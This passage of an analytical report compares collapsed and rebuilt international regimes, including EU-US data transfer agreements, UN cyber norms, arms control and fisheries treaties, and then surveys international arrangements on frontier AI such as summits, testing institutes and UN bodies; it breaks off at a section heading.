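The agreement that lets companies send Europeans' personal data to America has collapsed twice, and the European Union and the United States have replaced it each time. Talks on how states should behave in cyberspace also broke down but later resumed, while a telecommunications treaty has divided its members since 2012. The system of internet names and addresses kept working when American oversight ended.

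| Arrangement | What happened | What followed | Gap in months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour (data transfers) | Court struck it down, October 2015 | Privacy Shield, July 2016 | 9 | Rebuilt |
| Privacy Shield (data transfers) | Court struck it down, July 2020 | Data Privacy Framework, July 2023 | 36 | Rebuilt |
| UN norms for cyberspace | Experts failed to agree, June 2017 | Two agreed reports, March and May 2021 | 45 | No collapse, as the 2015 norms still stood |
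| Telecommunications regulations | States split over a new text, December 2012 | No text that both camps accept | – | No collapse, but still split |
| Internet names and numbers | US oversight ended, October 2016 | Oversight by users and firms | None | No collapse |

### Personal data crossing the Atlantic

Since 1995 EU law has barred companies, with some exceptions, from exporting personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. The United States has no general privacy law like Europe's, so in 2000 the European Commission accepted an arrangement called Safe Harbour. Companies that joined publicly promised to follow a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, could punish those that broke the promise.

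These promises did not bind American intelligence agencies. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of their surveillance in 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was exposing his data to the agencies. The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour on 6 October 2015. It held that a foreign country's data protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and objected that the agencies could read private communications on a general basis while Europeans had no legal remedy.

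The Commission adopted Privacy Shield nine months later. American officials gave written assurances about the limits of surveillance, and the State Department appointed an ombudsperson to handle European complaints. In July 2020 the court struck this down too, holding that the surveillance still went beyond what was strictly necessary and that the ombudsperson was neither independent of the government nor able to give intelligence agencies binding orders.

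The third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from 10 July 2023 and rests on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022. The order requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, and lists the purposes it may serve. Europeans can complain to an officer in the intelligence services and then appeal to a new Data Protection Review Court, whose decisions bind the agencies. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, calls the framework largely a copy of its predecessors. That is unfair on the question of complaints, because the court can order an agency to delete data and the earlier ombudsperson could not. But noyb is right that the court sits inside the Justice Department, and that a president could at any time change the order that created it.

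The first gap was short partly because the Commission had been asking for changes to Safe Harbour since 2013, so the negotiators already had a list of demands. The second was four times as long. Written assurances had failed, and the Americans now had to change how their agencies worked. Companies could meanwhile use standard contract terms approved by the Commission, which made the delay easier to bear. But in May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for relying on these terms and ordered it to stop the transfers. The new framework took effect seven weeks later, although the two sides had agreed its outline more than a year before.

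When arms treaties ended without a successor, at least one government usually wanted to be free of the limits. Here a court ended the agreement against the wishes of both governments, and both wanted it back. The case is therefore good evidence that cooperation returns quickly when both sides still want it, but weak evidence about rivals that no longer want limits. The negotiators also faced a difficulty that Fearon's bargaining model leaves out. They had to guess what terms would satisfy judges who took no part in the talks.

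They may have guessed wrong again. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework and lost on 3 September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down both earlier agreements. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) sets out his four grounds:

- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make it independent.
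- An executive order is not enough to make the review court a tribunal "established by law".
- American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The General Court thought it enough that judges could review the collection afterwards.
- The president can secretly add to the list of purposes for bulk collection.

The first two grounds are probably the most worth watching because they concern the weakness that brought down Privacy Shield. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) called the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington.

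On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause. EU law requires independent oversight of data protection, and noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision approving the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's data protection authorities asked the Commission in July to review it. At a conference in November, an American official said the FTC could still enforce companies' promises (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, said the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data.

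Klingvall's distinction matters because the court's earlier objections were about government access. But if the American constitution requires the president to control executive bodies, the review court's independence looks doubtful as well. As of 19 November 2026 Latombe was still waiting for a judgment, and Schrems was preparing a separate case but had not filed it. More than 3,700 organisations use the framework.

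### State conduct in cyberspace

In 2015 government experts from 20 states, meeting at the UN, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should use computer networks. Under these norms, a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure, such as its power supply, or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms.

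The next group, of 25 experts, failed to agree on a report in June 2017. The United States and its allies wanted the report to set out how the law on self-defence, countermeasures and armed conflict applies to cyber operations. Cuba's expert publicly objected that this would legitimise military responses to cyber incidents, and Russia and China also resisted it. The 2015 norms remained unchanged, so this was a failed negotiation, like the Soviet walkout from the missile talks in 1983, rather than the collapse of a regime.

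In late 2018 the General Assembly approved both a Russian proposal for a working group open to every UN member and a rival US proposal for another small group of experts. Having two groups meant that neither camp had to accept the other's forum, and many governments took part in both. The open group reached consensus in March 2021 and the expert group in May, and both reaffirmed the 2015 norms. The open group avoided part of the earlier dispute by leaving the law of armed conflict out of its conclusions. The experts included it, adding that it applies only during armed conflict and that mentioning it does not encourage conflict.

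A second open working group began that year. On 11 July 2025 it produced a consensus report that established the first permanent UN body on the subject, the Global Mechanism (Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*). The body meets every year and holds a review conference every five years.

The Global Mechanism spent much of 2026 on procedure. The opening session in March ended without an agreed agenda because Iran and Russia wanted changes to the chair's proposal, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Delegates adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027 when the first full session opened on 20 July. The chair, El Salvador's ambassador Egriselda López, named four countries to lead two working groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping states protect it. Nicaragua and Venezuela objected that all members should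 have chosen the leaders. States also argued over the right to block outside organisations from attending. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reports that delegates discussed topics ranging from ransomware to undersea cables and asked that the mechanism not duplicate the UN's separate work on AI.

The session produced no new rules. The working groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December, according to UNODA. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account from a Russian information security association, reports that Russia used the July meeting to press for legally binding agreements. Western governments have long resisted a treaty, partly because they suspect it would help governments control what people say online. Since the body works by consensus,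 either camp can hold up the other's proposals. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights organisation, warned in April that the new body could get stuck as its predecessor did if states read consensus as unanimity.

It is hard to show that the norms have constrained anyone. Hackers cut power to parts of western Ukraine in December 2015, five months after the experts agreed that states should leave such infrastructure alone. In June 2017, days after the next group of experts failed to agree, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine and caused billions of dollars in damage worldwide. Western governments attribute both attacks to Russian military intelligence, which Russia denies. American agencies also say that Chinese hackers have entered American energy and water networks to prepare for sabotage, which China denies.

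The norms give governments a standard to cite. When the EU blamed Russia for disabling a satellite network just before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, it said Russia had gone against expectations set by all UN members, including Russia. Citing the norms made the accusation clearer but imposed no penalty. The norms may have prevented some attacks, though I know of no good evidence for that.

The clearest test of a promise in this area is the separate agreement China and the United States made in September 2015 not to steal each other's trade secrets by hacking. Chinese intrusions into American companies fell, but the decline had begun about a year before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

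The Geneva Protocol, like the cyber norms, restricted the use of weapons without providing for inspections. But an army that released poison gas could not easily hide it, and the victim knew whom to retaliate against. A state can route a cyber attack through criminals or other proxies and deny it. Inspections would not easily fix this, because showing hacking tools to an inspector would make them useless. The norms are therefore easy to accept, which probably explains why consensus returned and why it has changed so little.

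### The telecommunications split

The International Telecommunication Regulations are a treaty under the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. The 1988 version mainly covered how national telephone companies connect international calls and divide the revenue. In December 2012 governments met in Dubai to update the treaty.

Russia, China and several Arab states proposed giving governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses. They withdrew the proposal, but the final text still had articles on network security and unwanted bulk messages. The United States and its allies feared that governments would use these articles to justify censorship. They also objected to an attached non-binding resolution that encouraged a larger ITU role in internet matters. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did. The 55 that did not sign included the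 United States, Japan, India and every EU member.

The new text took effect in 2015 among the states that accepted it, while the others, including the main states, remained bound by the 1988 version. So the treaty now exists in two versions, but it did not collapse.

The split remains. Under its *Resolution 146*, the ITU must keep reviewing the regulations, and its latest expert group met from 2023 until it delivered a final report in March 2026. Members still disagreed about whether to negotiate at all. The RCC, an organisation of telecoms authorities from former Soviet states, reported that at the group's January meeting Belarus, Tajikistan and the Russian companies MegaFon and Rostelecom were among those that proposed next steps on revising the regulations and calling a new world conference. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) opposes such a conference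 because it could revive the 2012 dispute. The society has a stake in the outcome, since it supports the engineers' organisations whose role a larger ITU might reduce.

The question went to the ITU's top decision-making conference in Doha, which ended on 27 November 2026. Some governments wanted to reopen the treaty and others wanted to end the review. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how delegates settled this and has restricted access to the provisional texts. Even if they ended the review, the two groups would still be under different rules.

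The division has lasted because it does so little harm. By 2012 phone companies mostly divided revenue through private contracts, and internet traffic had never depended on the treaty. In Fearon's model, a state that loses nothing by waiting has no reason to give way. The same governments still cooperate elsewhere in the ITU, for instance on allocating radio frequencies, where a lack of rules would cause interference for everyone. In Doha, 158 states signed the conference's final acts.

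### Why the naming system kept running

The domain name system translates names such as *example.org* into the numerical addresses that computers use to find one another. The root zone, a short file at the top of this system, lists every ending, such as .org or .fr, and the servers responsible for it. Until 2016 a California non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), coordinated the system under a contract with the US Commerce Department, whose officials had to approve each change to the file.

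Other governments disliked the United States alone overseeing the internet's domain name system, and more so after Snowden's revelations. In March 2014 the United States announced that it would give up this role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. Engineers, companies and campaigners spent two years designing the replacement. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a judge refused to block it, and the oversight contract lapsed on 1 October 2016.

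Internet users did not notice the handover, because the American government had never done the daily work. The company Verisign kept editing and distributing the root zone file, a dozen organisations kept running the servers that published it, and five regional registries kept handing out addresses. ICANN moved the technical staff into a subsidiary and signed contracts with the registries and the engineers' standards body, which can switch to another provider if the service is poor. New bylaws also let ICANN's communities, acting together, remove its board. This makes the handover more like the planned reorganisations among international organisations than like a recovery from collapse.

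The participants also had little reason to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, T is again what a participant gets by defecting alone, which here means setting up its own separate system of names. That participant could no longer reach everyone else reliably, so T is now smaller than R, the reward for staying together. If R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the patience needed for cooperation, (T − R)/(T − P), is −1, so cooperating is the better choice however little anyone cares about the future. The system therefore needed no inspectors or penalties, which is the main reason engineers and firms could run it without a treaty.

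Separation would also be stable, because once everyone had moved to rival systems, anyone who returned alone to the old one would get 0 instead of 1. The system is easy to keep together but might be hard to reunite after a split. In 2019 Russia passed a law requiring a national naming system that could work if the country lost its connection to the global one. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's .ru from the root zone. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the internet working. Removing .ru would have given Russia and others a strong reason to leave.

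Private management can break down as well. The African internet address registry spent about three years without a functioning board while courts in Mauritius heard lawsuits over its addresses. The addresses it had already issued kept working, but it did not elect a new board until September 2025.

Governments still argue over how much control they should have. At the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in 2003 and 2005, some wanted to put the naming system under intergovernmental oversight. The compromise was the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss policy but cannot make binding decisions. An adviser to the UN's later review of the summit, writing in APC's *The World Summit on the Information Society*, recalls intense arguments over internet governance at both meetings.

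That review, 20 years after the summit, ended in December 2025 with a General Assembly resolution that endorsed this mixed approach and made the forum permanent. The UN had previously renewed it for limited periods. The Internet Society welcomed the result but expected some governments to use the Doha conference to seek a larger role for the ITU in internet standards and network design. The resolution gave the forum no power over names and addresses, so ICANN and the registries still operate under their own contracts.

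## Which conditions separate the rebuilt regimes from the rest?

Cooperation usually returned when every pivotal state had come to see the lack of rules as harmful to itself. That was true of all eight collapsed regimes that states fully rebuilt, but of only one of the nine that still have no successor. Other explanations fit the 17 cases less well, and some cannot be tested against them.

### The six conditions

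The comparison covers 23 collapses, including six that ended in a partial rebuild. It leaves out the ozone treaty and the internet naming system, which never collapsed, and failed negotiations such as the missile talks of 1983. Six conditions could plausibly explain why some regimes came back:

- **Cost.** Each pivotal state saw the lack of rules as costly to itself.
- **Few.** No more than four states were pivotal.
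- **Check.** States could check compliance without exposing too much else.
- **Terms.** The new terms dealt with whatever had ended the old agreement. Where there is no successor, the question is whether any terms now on offer would do so.
- **Staff.** Experts, data or an organisation survived the gap.
- **Reversal.** States could still halt or undo the harm done during the gap.

Each condition applies at the time states signed the successor or, if there is none, in December 2026. Check is the hardest to judge. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) suggests asking how much a state can observe unaided, whether the inspected state can control what it reveals, and how easily it can hide things.

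In the table, Y means that a condition held and N means that it did not. Small letters mark judgements that could reasonably go the other way, and a plus sign marks a gap that is still open.

| Regime and collapse | Cause | Outcome | Gap, years | Cost | Few | Check | Terms | Staff | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II, 1986 | US alleged cheating | Rebuilt | 5.2 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
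| START I, 2009 | Expiry | Rebuilt | 0.3 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Poison gas, 1915 | Breach in war | Rebuilt | 10.2 | Y | y | Y | y | n | Y |
| Fur seals, 1941 | Japan left | Rebuilt | 15.3 | y | Y | Y | Y | y | Y |
| Salmon, 1992 | Expiry, fish moved | Rebuilt | 6.5 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Herring, 2002 | Norway wanted more | Rebuilt | 4.1 | y | N | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Safe Harbour, 2015 | Court ruling | Rebuilt | 0.8 | Y | Y | n | N | Y | Y |
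| Privacy Shield, 2020 | Court ruling | Rebuilt | 3.0 | Y | Y | y | y | Y | Y |
| Test moratorium, 1961 | Soviet tests | Partly | 1.9 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Fleet caps, 1936 | Japan wanted parity | Partly | 0 | N | Y | Y | N | Y | Y |
| Balloon bombing, 1905 | Expiry | Partly | 2.1 | N | N | Y | N | y | Y |
| CoCom, 1994 | Soviet bloc gone | Partly | 2.3 | y | N | y | Y | Y | y |
| Mackerel, 2009 | Fish moved | Partly | 4.3 | N | y | Y | N | Y | Y |
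| Mackerel, 2020 | Brexit | Partly | 3.5 | n | N | Y | y | Y | Y |
| Warship limits, 1939 | War | Not | 87+ | N | y | Y | N | N | Y |
| Fur seals, 1984 | US Senate did not approve extension | Not | 42+ | N | Y | Y | N | Y | Y |
| ABM Treaty, 2002 | US wanted defences | Not | 24+ | N | Y | Y | N | n | y |
| CFE Treaty, 2007 | Russia suspended | Not | 19+ | N | N | N | n | y | y |
| Herring, 2012 | Faroes wanted more | Not | 14+ | n | N | Y | N | Y | Y |
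| Iran deal, 2018 | US left | Not | 8.6+ | y | Y | N | N | y | n |
| INF Treaty, 2019 | US left, alleged cheating | Not | 7.3+ | N | Y | n | N | Y | Y |
| Open Skies, 2020 | US left | Not | 6.0+ | N | Y | n | N | Y | Y |
| New START, 2026 | Expiry | Not | 0.8+ | n | Y | n | N | Y | Y |

States signed 12 of the 14 full or partial successors within six and a half years of the old regime's collapse. The two longer gaps, for poison gas and fur seals, each included a world war. Seven of the nine regimes without a successor collapsed more than six and a half years ago.

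| Condition held | Rebuilt (8) | Partly rebuilt (6) | Not rebuilt (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Few | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Check | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Terms | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Staff | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Reversal | 8 | 6 | 8 |

### Reading the counts

Cost and Terms separate the groups most sharply, but both are partly circular. A government that signs a treaty has usually decided that it is better off with one, so it is easy to infer Cost from the signature itself. Some cases have evidence from before the signing. Gorbachev told the Politburo in 1987 that matching the Americans would ruin his plans, and Canada closed much of its coho fishery a year before the salmon deal. The evidence is thinner for the 1957 seal agreement and the 2007 herring agreement.

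The terms condition is worse in this respect. If states have not signed anything, at least one of them probably still objects to what is on offer, so we learn little from a score of none out of nine. Comparing the successors with one another is more useful. Privacy Shield did not remove the cause of the previous collapse, and it fell within four years. The 2014 mackerel deal offered nothing that Iceland would accept, and it lasted less than seven years. But the 2007 herring deal gave Norway the larger share it wanted, and it lasted only six years.

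The Check condition held for 13 of the 14 successors and for four of the nine regimes that had no successor. Coe and Vaynman offer separate support from the years between the world wars, when the great powers limited warships but never armies or air forces. The British Admiralty thought nobody needed inspectors to count large ships, which took years to build, usually in the open. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, because civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers and conscription gave France a reserve of trained mechanics. Britain refused inspectors because the Admiralty feared they would find some of its stocks of war material at "a dangerously low level", and that France would then doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

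This evidence is good for the number of ships but weaker for their size. Japan hid how large the *Yamato* was, although no treaty bound it by then. The Check condition also held for the ABM Treaty, the warship limits, the seals and the herring, none of which has a successor today. In all four cases, at least one pivotal state has little reason to want the limits back.

The number of pivotal states made almost no difference. Most of the regimes that were not rebuilt needed the consent of only two or three governments, and having few parties may make rebuilding harder, because the others cannot carry on without the one that refuses. Expert staff also remained available in nearly every case. The two exceptions among the regimes not rebuilt, warships and missile defence, have been gone for 87 and 24 years, so the loss of expertise could as easily be a result of the long gap as a cause of it.

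The harm from collapse was reversible in 22 of the 23 cases. States can scrap missiles and stop fishing, and the herring and seals recovered once. Because almost every case meets this condition, the count cannot show whether it matters. Testing it would require several regimes whose collapse did permanent harm. Only the Iran deal comes close, because Iran cannot unlearn what it learned by enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

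### Cases that break the pattern

Iran is the one case in which both sides are badly hurt by having no rules and still have none. Iran has suffered sanctions and bombing, while the United States faces a less constrained nuclear programme and repeated closures of the Strait of Hormuz. The missing conditions are probably Check and Terms. Coe and Vaynman pointed out that the 2015 deal required close monitoring of civilian plants but none of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered targeting information. Since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites in 2025, Iran has had more reason to fear any inspection. It still lacks a guarantee against another American withdrawal.

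Privacy Shield is an exception in the other direction. Europeans had few ways to check what American intelligence agencies did, but both governments wanted the data to flow, and that was enough to produce an agreement.

The test ban of 1963 met all six conditions but restored only part of the old regime. It met them because the negotiators, unable to agree on how to check underground tests, left them out. The original, complete ban fails the Check condition. States can sometimes meet a condition by dropping the part of the rule that violates it, which is one way partial rebuilds happen.

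The other route is to rebuild without the states that object. In four of the six partial rebuilds (the 1936 naval treaty, the 1907 ban on bombing from balloons and both sets of mackerel deals), at least one important state did not want the rules, but the others signed anyway because some restraint was still worth having. This cannot work between two rivals, which helps explain why none of the six agreements lost since 2002 has even a partial successor.

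### Did a thaw or new leaders do the work?

A rival view is that agreements return when relations improve, so these details matter little. NIPP, which doubts that arms control can work between hostile states, adds that the United States tends to keep observing an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. That describes some Cold War disputes better than recent ones, since the United States was the first to leave four of the six agreements lost since 2002.

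Improved relations cannot explain why the fisheries and data regimes were rebuilt, because the governments that signed were mostly on good terms throughout. For the other regimes, the years around 2010 offer a useful test. American and Russian relations improved, and the two countries signed New START, but they did not restore limits on missile defence or on conventional forces in Europe. The improvement in relations was common to all three cases, but only with New START did both sides expect to lose something they valued, the inspections, if they failed to agree.

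Hostility does not rule out an agreement either. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban ten months after nearly going to war over Cuba. Better relations probably speed up a deal both sides already have reason to want.

The argument that new leaders make rebuilding more likely is better developed. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She argues that such agreements become more likely when political upheaval makes states less certain about a rival.

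As an invented example, suppose a state gains 5 from a deal if its rival is honest and loses 6 if the rival cheats. Intrusive inspections would reduce that loss to 2, but they would also expose secrets, which would lower the state's payoff by 1 whatever the rival does.

- If the rival is 10 per cent likely to be honest, the state expects to lose 4.9 without inspections and 2.3 with them, so it refuses both.
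- At 50 per cent, it expects to lose 0.5 without inspections and gain 0.5 with them, so it accepts an inspected deal.
- At 90 per cent, it expects to gain 3.9 without inspections and 3.3 with them, so it does not bother with inspectors.

Uncertainty can make an agreement with strong monitoring possible for the first time between old enemies, which Vaynman calls "risking". It also gives states that used to trust each other a reason to replace an informal understanding with a formal agreement and light reporting, which she calls "hedging". Her main example is the INF Treaty. American officials were unsure whether Gorbachev's government meant to cooperate, and a Soviet memo from December 1986 described Reagan as being in a "serious position" at home.

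Vaynman (2014), in a dissertation also titled *Enemies in Agreement*, tested the idea on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Changes of leader and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other causes. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of 23 cases, but it covers all agreements between adversaries, most of which did not follow a collapse.

The evidence from collapsed regimes is mixed on whether a change of leaders helps rebuilding. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both in office when the test moratorium ended and when their governments signed the test ban. The United States has changed presidents four times since it left the ABM Treaty, without returning to limits on missile defenses. But New START is the only nuclear arms treaty that Russia and the United States have signed since 2002, and they signed it during the four years when Putin was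 not president. This is only suggestive, because talks had begun in 2006, while he was still president.

New leaders seem to matter mostly by changing what a government regards as costly. Gorbachev had the same arsenals and economy as his predecessors but drew a different conclusion from them. If leaders matter in this way, a change of leader is one way the Cost condition can be met rather than a rival explanation.

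### Was a crisis needed?

Only two of the 14 successors followed an emergency that could plausibly have frightened governments into agreeing. The test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the Geneva Protocol followed the gas attacks of the First World War. The salmon and mackerel negotiators faced falling stocks, which put pressure on them more slowly. No comparable emergency occurred in the gap before START I, New START or the 2007 herring deal.

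Even in the Cuban case, the crisis was not enough by itself. Kennedy's administration had set up the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961, the month Soviet testing resumed. Buchleiter shows in *Crises as Catalysts* that before the crisis the agency had worked out a limited ban that needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. In September 1962, a month before the crisis, its director told a Senate committee that some steps might soon be negotiable. After the crisis, the agency's proposals became the basis of the treaty.

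Buchleiter hoped in October 2022 that nuclear danger over Ukraine might have a similar effect, but admitted the chances were remote. Four years later, Russia and the United States have lost a treaty and have not agreed on a new one.

*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) explains why a crisis might help revive arms control and why it often doesn't. Leaders have not seen the lack of an agreement as harmful enough to worry about, and the Cuban missile crisis made the danger vivid. But Weisiger doubts that the Able Archer scare of 1983, or the false alarms caused by faulty equipment, changed governments' views much. A crisis over Ukraine could also convince Russian leaders that nuclear threats work. Iran fits this more pessimistic view, since the attacks of 2025 were a crisis and ended the talks then under way.

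### How fragile are these results?

The six partial rebuilds could go in either group, so both groupings are worth trying. The table gives the share of cases in which each condition held.

| Condition | Partial rebuilds count as rebuilt (14 against 9) | Partial rebuilds count as not rebuilt (8 against 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 71% against 11% | 100% against 20% |
| Few | 71% against 78% | 88% against 67% |
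| Check | 93% against 44% | 88% against 67% |
| Terms | 71% against 0% | 88% against 20% |
| Staff | 93% against 78% | 88% against 87% |
| Reversal | 100% against 89% | 100% against 93% |

Cost and Terms separate the rebuilt regimes from the rest whether or not partial rebuilds count as successes. Check separates them clearly only if partial rebuilds do count, because compliance was easy enough to check in all six of them. This makes sense if being able to check compliance makes some agreement possible but doesn't settle how much states will accept.

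The doubtful judgements, marked with small letters, matter more. If every one that could weaken the pattern were reversed, and partial rebuilds were left out, Cost would hold in six of the eight rebuilt cases and three of the nine without a successor, a smaller difference than before. Check would hold in six of eight and seven of nine, so its difference would disappear. Most of the difference in Check depends on whether Russia's present resistance to inspections reflects a real fear of exposure or is a way of punishing the United States over Ukraine. Both are plausible, and I would not rely much on Check alone.

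The small number of cases adds to the doubt. If Check made no difference, a split at least as favourable as seven of eight against four of nine would still occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time. For Cost the figure is well below 1 per cent. These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but they are not. Eight of the 23 are mainly about the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, and another eight are repeated collapses over seals, herring, mackerel and data. The cases are also a selection, and anyone who judges them knows how they ended.

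Some of the failures may be temporary. Jacobson's *The Crisis in Arms Control* reported general agreement in January 1984 that arms control was in serious trouble, after the Soviet Union had broken off two sets of talks. The INF Treaty followed within four years and START I within eight. New START and Open Skies are the two recent losses that have not yet lasted longer than the longest peacetime gap. Without them, Cost holds in one of seven missing regimes and Check in four, which again leaves the Cost result intact and weakens the Check result.

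### Do other comparisons agree?

No study seems to have compared treaty collapses in this way, but research on states that leave and rejoin organisations offers a partial check. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas name three occasions for a return: the organisation changes, politics at home shifts, or the disadvantages of being outside become clear. These correspond closely to Terms, the argument about new leaders, and Cost. The Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community in 2003 because it was short of foreign currency and its yearly contribution was $550,000, and rejoined once its finances had improved. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 partly because it did not want China to shape global standards in its absence.

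Their explanation of why states leave also shows why the return rate of about one-half is a poor guide here. They find that withdrawal is usually a last attempt to renegotiate, and that it is most common among declining states that expect a worse bargain later. Rising states do better to wait. Norway left to demand more herring and got a larger share, but the United States left the ABM and INF treaties because it wanted to build what they banned. China's refusal to discuss limits while its arsenal is still growing also fits the finding that rising states benefit from waiting.

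In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), an interview about their book, the two scholars accept that future exits may not follow the historical pattern.

*The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2025) argues that treaties reached through hard disagreement are often more durable than those that nearly everyone supported. The history of American arms control partly supports this. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, and presidents later withdrew from both. New START passed by a much narrower margin and ran its full term, including an extension. But START I, approved by 93 votes to 6, also ran its full term.

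The more worrying finding is that when a state leaves a treaty, the other members go on to ratify fewer agreements with it. Schmidt found this in *Damaged Relations*, using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations. A successor would need those same members. None of the six conditions captures this effect, although Iran's demand for a guarantee is a clear example of it.

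## What international rules for frontier AI exist, and have any collapsed?

All 23 collapsed regimes had rules that the main states once accepted, but frontier AI has no comparable rules. No international agreement limits how powerful a model a state or its companies may build, or requires the United States or China to test one before release. States have issued statements, opened talks and set up institutions, and some companies have made promises, but only a few of these measures restrict anyone.

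| Arrangement | What it restricts | What has happened to it | Collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit statements | Nothing | US refused one in 2025, signed the next | No |
| Network of testing institutes | Nothing | Still working, under a new name | No |
| Council of Europe convention | AI uses that threaten human rights | Opened for signature in 2024 | No |
| UN panel and dialogue | Nothing | Created in 2025 | No |
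| US–China talks | Nothing | Lapsed in 2025, resumed in 2026 | No |
| US–China statement on nuclear decisions | One military use of AI | Still stands | No |
| Controls on AI chips | Sales to China | Loosened, then partly tightened | No, as China never accepted them |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing yet | Proposed in November 2026 | No |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | One company | Dropped in February 2026 | Not a regime between states |

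### The summits

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and three more have followed.

| Summit | Signatories of the main statement | US | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | No |
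| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At Bletchley, the signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and promised to study the risks together. The ministers at Seoul went a little further and said they would work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. They have not agreed on any, and China did not sign the Seoul statement.

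The Paris statement was mostly about access to AI and its effect on the environment. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against excessive regulation, while Britain complained that the text had too little on national security. In New Delhi the United States signed again, but the declaration offered only voluntary initiatives. More countries have signed as the summits have focused less on catastrophic risk. This looks like the history of the UN's cyber norms, which states accepted easily because they gave up little by doing so.

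The Paris summit was a setback for cooperation but not a collapse, because the Bletchley declaration contained no binding rules for the United States to abandon. In Krasner's terms, the signatories shared a principle, that people should keep dangerous AI under control, but never agreed on rules to go with it.

### Testing institutes, a convention and the UN

In Seoul, ten countries and the EU also agreed to connect their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as members. The institutes compare methods and run tests together, but the network cannot block a model's release, and China is not a member.

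In 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own, and the network later did the same. Testing continued, so the change is mainly in emphasis. The British institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

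The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only one of these that is a treaty. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention requires parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not bind a state until that state ratifies it. It also exempts national security and does not limit which models a government can build.

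The UN General Assembly created an annual dialogue among governments and a panel of 40 scientists who summarise research on AI in August 2025. Neither can make rules, and both leave out military uses. The United States voted against the list of panel members in February 2026.

Company leaders have asked the UN for more than governments have. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Security Council that states begin with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to check one another's commitments. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this with President Trump's promise to the General Assembly a day earlier to reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

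China has meanwhile started its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which opened in July 2026 with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. Beijing presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI rather than restrict it, so it's unlikely to produce limits on frontier models.

### What Washington and Beijing have said to each other

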